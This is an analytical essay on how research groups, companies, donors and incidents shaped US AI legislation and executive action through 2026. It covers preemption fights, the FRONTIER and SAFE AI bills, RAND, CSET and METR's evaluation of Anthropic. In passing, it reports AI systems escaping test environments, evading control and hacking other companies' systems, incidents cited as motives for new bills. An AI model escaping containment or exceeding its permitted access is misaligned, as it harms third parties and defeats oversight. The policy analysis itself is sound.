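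Nvidia had argued that the controls would push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Former officials and researchers who supported the controls objected to the new policy, without success. No new study had shown the original reasoning was wrong. A different president weighed sales against security differently, and he could change the policy without a vote in Congress.

The dispute was continuing in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in both chambers where members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. If chips did reach China this way, a strict rule would have accomplished less than its text suggests, and a study that only compared the rule with earlier reports would overstate the researchers'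 success.

### A "learning period" without state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2024 Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, proposed that Congress pause new AI regulation for a "learning period". Congress had imposed similar pauses before, and had used the same term. A 1998 law barred new state taxes on internet access, and a 2004 law temporarily barred most federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft.

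Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked technology executives about a ten-year "learning period" for state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. Within days House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. "Learning period" is a fairly distinctive phrase, so it is better evidence of R Street's influence than a general preference for light regulation would be. But OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, and other companies wanted it too. R Street therefore has a stronger claim to the idea of a temporary pause than to the goal of relief from state laws.

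The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. One weakness of the proposal, as Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something*, was that it would have replaced state AI laws "with essentially nothing". Bullock works on AI law at LawAI, a research nonprofit, and describes himself as an AI safety advocate, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the later proposals all offered some federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws.

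Groups that want less regulation usually benefit when Congress does nothing. Here they needed Congress to act, because states were already passing AI laws. This put them at the disadvantage that groups seeking new rules normally face.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. He created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order could not repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois adopted its own law on frontier models that year.

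### Preemption shrinks

The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The same week, a frontier developer published a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises as "reverse federalism". The blueprint would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and stop states from going further.

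| Proposal | State laws it would have overridden | What it offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all laws specific to AI, for ten years | No federal rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports and audits |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and a federal power to block models |
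| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Federal evaluations and a power to block models |

Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock, from the other side of the safety debate, thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its preemption made it harmful overall. No court had interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in an earlier preemption law, so nobody could be sure which state laws would survive.

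Bullock asked for narrower preemption, and by December the revised FRONTIER bill no longer preempted stronger state laws. This is weak evidence that Bullock's article mattered, because child safety groups and members of both parties had also objected, and Obernolte, the main supporter of preemption, had not formally joined Trahan's revised version. The revision also went further than Bullock asked, since Bullock would have accepted a bill that replaced only the state laws on frontier models.

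R Street's proposal and its successors were on the federal agenda for a year and a half, a considerable achievement for a think tank's idea. But Congress enacted no form of preemption, and supporters had to offer more each time. Hashim and colleagues call preemption's absence from the December bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

### Which events moved Washington in 2026

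The White House changed course before the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, the event to which people often date the shift in federal attitudes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. Bullock reports that, according to Trahan's own account, the announcement persuaded her to support the June draft. In early June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, with the National Security Agency leading the reviews of offensive cyber capabilities.

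On 12 June the administration went further and used the export control law behind the chip controls to forbid Anthropic, an American company, from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock, who was unsure whether the decision was wise, described it as an improvised licensing system and argued that it made a proper law urgent.

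The Hugging Face break-in became public in July. Several members of Congress introduced bills around the same time:

- On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).
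- The same day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) records.
- Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed monitoring how well AI systems can carry out AI research. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* justifies this partly by a system that had escaped its testing environment the month before.

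Only the Whitesides and Harrigan bill has good testimony linking it to the incident. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, so its basic structure predates the incident. It shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomed this change in view of that week's events. But New York's RAISE Act already used 72 hours, so the sponsors may have been responding to the incident, copying New York, or both.

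In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about AI. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were then negotiating a bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes the bill as a "duty of care" that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

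The talks lost momentum within days. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. By 16 September, the window for passing a law before November's elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill.

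These reports are some evidence against the objection that analysts recognise policy windows only in hindsight. The election date was fixed, and Rozen noted on 11 September that the House would sit for only one more week before the election and the Senate for three, so it was predictable when the window would close. The senators' failure to agree in time was harder to predict, and the calendar alone does not explain it.

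### Where the provisions came from

Three bills dominated the debate by early December. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of their draft SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

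Much of this came from earlier bills and outside proposals. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from SB 53. The draft also followed SB 53 in applying its requirements to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although California's expert group had advised against thresholds based on company size.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) has an even clearer match. Its definition of risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user, and crimes such as "theft by false pretense". SB 53 uses nearly the same words, which is strong evidence that federal staff used the California law. The similarity is much weaker evidence that they used the research behind that law, because anyone copying the law would also have copied its wording.

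Some proposals came from Congress itself. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft included a longstanding bipartisan bill to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main evaluator of AI models, a permanent legal basis. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both proposals predate Mythos.

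| Provision | Earlier version | Proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SAFE AI, FRONTIER |
| Licensed private auditors (IVOs) | Clark and Hadfield's "regulatory markets" | MONITOR, FRONTIER |
| Licences for advanced models | *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), as an option | MONITOR |
| Mandatory federal tests | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | SAFE AI, with government evaluators inside companies |
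| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Lieu and Moran's bill |
| Limits on the growth of AI capabilities | Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause | SAFE AI |

The last row contains the largest change. Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE AI as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and AI systems that improve themselves. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but a general pause is much less targeted than limits an agency sets for each company.

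A frontier developer may have helped to put self-improvement on the agenda. Its June blueprint called for CAISI to measure "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help build better ones, and SAFE AI would also let CAISI restrict it. The company is unlikely to be the original source of the concern, since independent researchers had written about the danger for decades, but it may have made the subject respectable to legislators.

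Other details look new in AI legislation, even if they have precedents elsewhere. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they assess. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* connects this with lessons from finance. SAFE AI would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Legal scholars, including Gabriel Weil in 2024, had already proposed stricter liability for AI developers, but SAFE AI's wording could equally be a response to the harm done to Hugging Face.

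None of these bills had become law, so they are evidence only of agenda influence. They show that legislators took up an idea, not that it changed what any company must do. Sponsors can also be more ambitious in a bill they do not expect to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so a bill announced on 3 December was probably meant to set the terms for the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

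SAFE AI's contents could still change a great deal. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and SB 813 lost its proposed commission in the last weeks before the final votes. Most of SAFE AI's measures would start only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

### An insider's warning compared with published research

Political attention surged within days of Coxon's resignation. Rozen reported on 11 September that warnings from researchers who had left leading companies, and reports of AI agents hacking outside systems, had intensified concern. Two days later, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) opened *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* by mentioning that week's "news and warnings". On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that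 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. It is hard to find a research report on AI that had a comparable effect in one week.

Insiders who resign from an AI company have some advantages over a think tank. They may have seen unreleased models and internal discussions that outsiders can't, and giving up a well-paid job makes them seem sincere. A resignation is also a story about a person, which journalists can report the same day. The story format probably explains only part of insiders' influence, since the legislators whom Schiff and Schiff emailed in 2021 responded about equally to stories and expert information.

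However, the resignation's effect is hard to separate from that of the July break-in. The senators cannot have worked out a duty of care, court challenges and partial preemption in the few days after Coxon left, so their talks must have begun earlier. The July and August bills also came before the resignation. Coxon's warning probably brought forward some statements and made others more urgent, in a debate that was already growing.

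The warning is much less evident in the text of the bills. None of their main provisions can be traced specifically to Coxon, and several clearly descend from earlier laws and proposals. The text of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, for example, had existed since 2025, and the September alarm gave its sponsors a reason to demand a vote. This agrees with Kingdon's theory and with Birkland's finding about focusing events.

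Legislators have cited both incidents and expert warnings to explain their proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced SAFE AI. In it, Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", and invited experts to comment on the text. Neither named a report. Politicians have reason to mention events that voters have heard of, so this omission does not show that published research was unimportant, but it does make the research's influence harder to document.

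Other researchers usually can't check an insider's warning, and a sincere employee may be wrong about the risk or about how typical their experience was. Opponents can inspect the method of a published study. If a bill needs votes from legislators who distrust the insider, published research may therefore matter more at the vote than it did when the insider first raised the alarm.

### Two coalitions and a leaked draft

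By November Congress had two possible bipartisan alliances on AI, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. One joins progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who distrust large tech companies and might support pauses or limits on data centres. The other joins members of both parties who want faster adoption of AI with some safeguards. The Center favours the second, so its description of the first is not neutral.

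The centre nevertheless wants more federal money for AI safety research and support for the government's standards centre. Bullock, who worries much more about catastrophic risks, also wants a stronger federal evaluator. They may agree on this institution because each expects it to do something different. Jacobson and colleagues suspected the same of Republicans and Democrats in early state votes. A group that proposes better public testing can therefore find allies in both camps without changing anyone's core beliefs.

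Outside groups can also change what companies ask Congress for. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The timing and Anthropic's response make it likely that the objections influenced the company. But the draft is a lobbying document, not law, and the promise to revise it does not show how much of the criticism Anthropic would accept.

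### The White House accord and its auditors

While the Senate talks stalled, the White House made its own agreement with the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. Congress has given the force no authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). By mid-October it had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

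The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, provides a small test of whether late advice can succeed. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes recommendations that one of its experts, Vinh Nguyen, made for the new force in early October. The companies had already signed the accord, so Nguyen's advice cannot explain its four commitments. His advice could still affect how the force carries them out, or whether Clayton lets the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, which the plan allows. If the force's later decisions included a detail that was in Nguyen's proposals but not in the accord, that would be evidence of influence.

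On 3 December the White House published dates for meeting the commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

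The White House may have taken the idea for the audit commitment from California's proposals, the Illinois law, the licensed auditors in the June draft or the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the Illinois bill, so agreeing to hire an auditor was probably a small concession. Research groups kept promoting the idea, but there is no public evidence that any of them persuaded the White House to adopt it.

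Unlike the bills, the accord may change what companies do within weeks. But it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own auditor. Bullock criticised the same arrangement in the Illinois law because it rewards lenient auditors. The June draft would have let CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licences. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract.

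## Money, staff and access: interviews and reporting on independence

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to offend it. Research groups can have similar ties. Donors pay the groups' staff, former colleagues work in the offices they advise, and evaluators can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Any of these ties might explain a group's influence better than its research. A senator who adopts a think tank's proposal may have been impressed by its research, or may rely on an aide paid by the think tank's main donor.

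Most of the evidence on this comes from interviews, journalism and official letters. These sources can show that a tie existed, and sometimes that an official received a draft, but they seldom show what the official would have done otherwise.

### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company has not captured officials if its lobbying fails or if it persuades them to adopt a rule that serves the public interest.

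Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence government and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

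Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 expert interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in ten, and one example was a large company donation to a think tank. Information management, in which companies selectively release what they know, came up in nine. Companies can therefore use research groups to influence officials, though such groups can also limit industry influence.

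These counts show what the experts considered important, not how often it happened. Most of the interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, and company staff might have described the same meetings differently. The list may also have prompted some answers.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about weak regulation or no regulation, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Interviewees named 14 aims for regulation, which makes capture hard to identify. If a bill fails, someone who wants to prevent accidents may see capture in an outcome that someone who wants faster innovation may think met the public's needs.

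A later study used news coverage instead. Researchers from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon compiled 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and looked for them in 100 articles published around the final EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026). The most common cases involved arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or disputed interpretations of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

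The number of cases depends on what journalists chose to report, and private meetings often go unreported. It also depends on what the researchers counted as capture. A company that warns about red tape may be right, or sincere but wrong, and its warning may persuade nobody. Companies repeatedly gave this warning during the EU negotiations, but the final Act still imposed binding duties on their models. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes the researchers acknowledging that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

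### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation is financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

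Open Philanthropy was mainly concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Critics told Politico that its network would distract Congress from problems such as bias and lost privacy, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that neither it nor its grantees were motivated by money. He added that rules on the most advanced models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. According to a 2022 document that Politico found, however,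 the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity.

This reporting is strong evidence that the fellows had access but weak evidence that they changed policy. Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had added to a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licences. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and another senator's fellow specialised in biosecurity.

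Fortune (2023) repeated Politico's findings within days, so it adds almost no new evidence. The article described the influence as covert, although Horizon had listed its fellows on its website.

The fellowships may matter more in the long run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable account written for donors, reports that everyone who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. But people who apply for the fellowship probably want that career already. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Washington lacked staff with technical knowledge. Congress had closed its technology office in 1995, and a private donor was now paying for some of the expertise it needed.

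### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is a research institute cited by think tanks on both the left and the right, and its influence on AI policy is better documented than almost any other group's. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND told Politico that Matheny had no financial interest in the company and that no funder could influence its analysis.

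President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for the section requiring developers to report on advanced models. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised this reporting in a hostile letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, while a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

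DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also quotes RAND's reply that its purpose is to research important subjects and share the results. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. If RAND proposed the requirement to report, it affected what the order did, but it may have affected only the wording and details if the White House had already decided to require reports.

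Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, had given Congress on 19 September. RAND may already have been sending drafts to the White House by then, so the testimony and the order may have had a common source, which would make the match less striking. Still, the drafts and Matheny's acknowledgement make it likely that the order would have been different without RAND. The reporting threshold of 10^26 operations could also have reached the White House through the drafts, though it is not clear from the letter who chose the number.

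RAND's connections probably helped. Alstott had worked in the White House with Matheny, and officials might have ignored the same draft from a stranger. But those connections did not get RAND's staff everything they wanted. In April 2023 Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing AI developers with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Neither Congress nor Biden's order introduced licensing.

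Politico's October story about RAND's funding and Alstott's plan appeared 17 days before Biden signed the order. The publicity did not stop the White House from using RAND's work, but it gave opponents material for later criticism. In his letter, Cruz raised the funding and also accused RAND of having supported censorship.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He had promised during the campaign to repeal it, so RAND's donors probably made no difference to that decision. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

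### Whether donors change minds

The chip export controls raise a similar question about the independence of Georgetown's CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought his former colleague Ben Buchanan into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan helped design the controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

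Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Biden and Trump had both hired AI experts under the same law.

The timing suggests that the controls did not begin as a favour to Anthropic's investors. In 2020 CSET published its argument for restricting chipmaking technology, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic the following year. The investment could have affected later lobbying, but not the original research. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

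The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. A donor can therefore have a large effect without changing anyone's conclusions. Suppose 30 researchers want chip controls, 30 oppose them, and a foundation pays only the supporters to work on the subject full time. All 60 could be honest, but officials would hear from supporters much more often. CSET's influence was therefore partly Open Philanthropy's, even if CSET's donors never asked it to change what it wrote.

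### Industry money and election spending

The same questions apply to company money. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), by a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, describes earlier Politico reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. The arrangement was much like Horizon's, but the donor's financial interest in AI was more direct.

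Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) examines the Searchlight Institute, which encourages Democrats to regulate AI more lightly. Its previously undisclosed board included Simone Coxe, a large Democratic donor with a stake in the chip company Nvidia. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and opposes Searchlight's politics, but Coxe's board seat and Nvidia stake are relevant whatever the magazine's motives.

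Coxe's stake does not show that she changed Searchlight's advice. Its staff may have held the same views before they met her, just as CSET's researchers may have favoured chip controls before they received a grant. It is fairer to complain that readers could not see her stake and allow for it. The same complaint can apply to the other side. Alstott asked people who received his licensing plan to keep it "off the public internet", and RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

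Funding matters more when readers have to take a report's judgments on trust than when they can check its reasoning. An industry-funded nonprofit coordinated the cryptographers' 1997 report on key escrow, but the report could still persuade because other experts were able to verify its arguments.

People also move from government to companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the British Parliament's science and technology committee, wrote to the minister for AI about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had considered. Her letter documents the conflict but no misuse of Clifford's position.

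Companies funded both sides of the 2026 election spending on AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz backed the super PAC that opposed strict rules, and Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, one of the rival groups. A group that wants strict rules may therefore also take industry money.

This spending can make research look more or less influential than it is. A legislator who fears an advertising campaign may drop a bill and cite a think tank's warning about innovation. Another may win election with a safety group's help and then cite a report on catastrophic risk. Both citations would be symbolic. Donors also choose candidates who already agree with them, so a supported candidate's vote is weak evidence that the money changed the vote. Better evidence would be a legislator changing position soon after the spending began when similar legislators did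 not.

Only four of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 pointed to donations and gifts, but the interviews took place before these super PACs existed.

### What METR could see and what it could show

Besides money, evaluators need permission to examine a company's private data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic adds that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

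In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this for eleven weeks, holding around 15 interviews and studying data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free credits for using Anthropic's models.

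METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Both figures were uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

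Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

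Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement could have been true and still have misled most readers.

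METR still disagreed with Anthropic on some points despite its access to the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a small and poorly framed staff survey. After the autumn work, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access after the criticism in May, which is some evidence that it was not trading access for favorable reviews, although it might react differently to a finding that threatened a product.

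A company also decides who can examine it. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute. If companies mostly admit evaluators when they expect tolerable results, published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is. Evaluators who need private data for their best work also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that hold it, even if they take no money from those companies. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which reduces its dependence on any one of them.

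On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the complete report. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He said commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

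A legislator used an evaluator's findings to demand information from a company, which is clear uptake, but the exchange had not yet changed any policy. The findings also did not put self-improving AI on the agenda in Washington, because members of Congress had proposed monitoring it in July, before the findings appeared.

### Independence or allies

One interpretation is that research influences policy because officials trust people with no stake in the result. Anthropic invited METR because the public had little reason to accept the company's own account of its risks. The National Research Council's encryption study may have gained influence in the same way.

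The evidence could also mean that allies and insiders matter more than independence. RAND's drafts reached people its staff already knew, and CSET's researchers took jobs in the White House. In Idaho, bail insurers with an obvious financial interest helped write a law. The experiment by Camp and colleagues cannot show whether neutrality or insider status matters more, because the staffer who outperformed an outside advocate had both.

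Allies probably matter more than independence in getting a proposal into a draft, particularly when one office controls the decision. A president can sign an order without persuading any opponents. This made RAND's contacts especially valuable, but it also left the order vulnerable when a president from the other party took office. Independence should matter more when a measure needs votes from people who distrust its supporters, or when a claim depends on evidence that few people can see. Even then it has limits, as Byrne did not dispute METR's honesty but still wanted to see the evidence.

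This judgment may give too much weight to connections, because journalists are more likely to write about a proposal that succeeded through a personal network than one that an official found in a public report. Researchers could test the judgment by sending officials the same briefing and randomly varying whether it names the group's donors and whether a trusted colleague passes it on.
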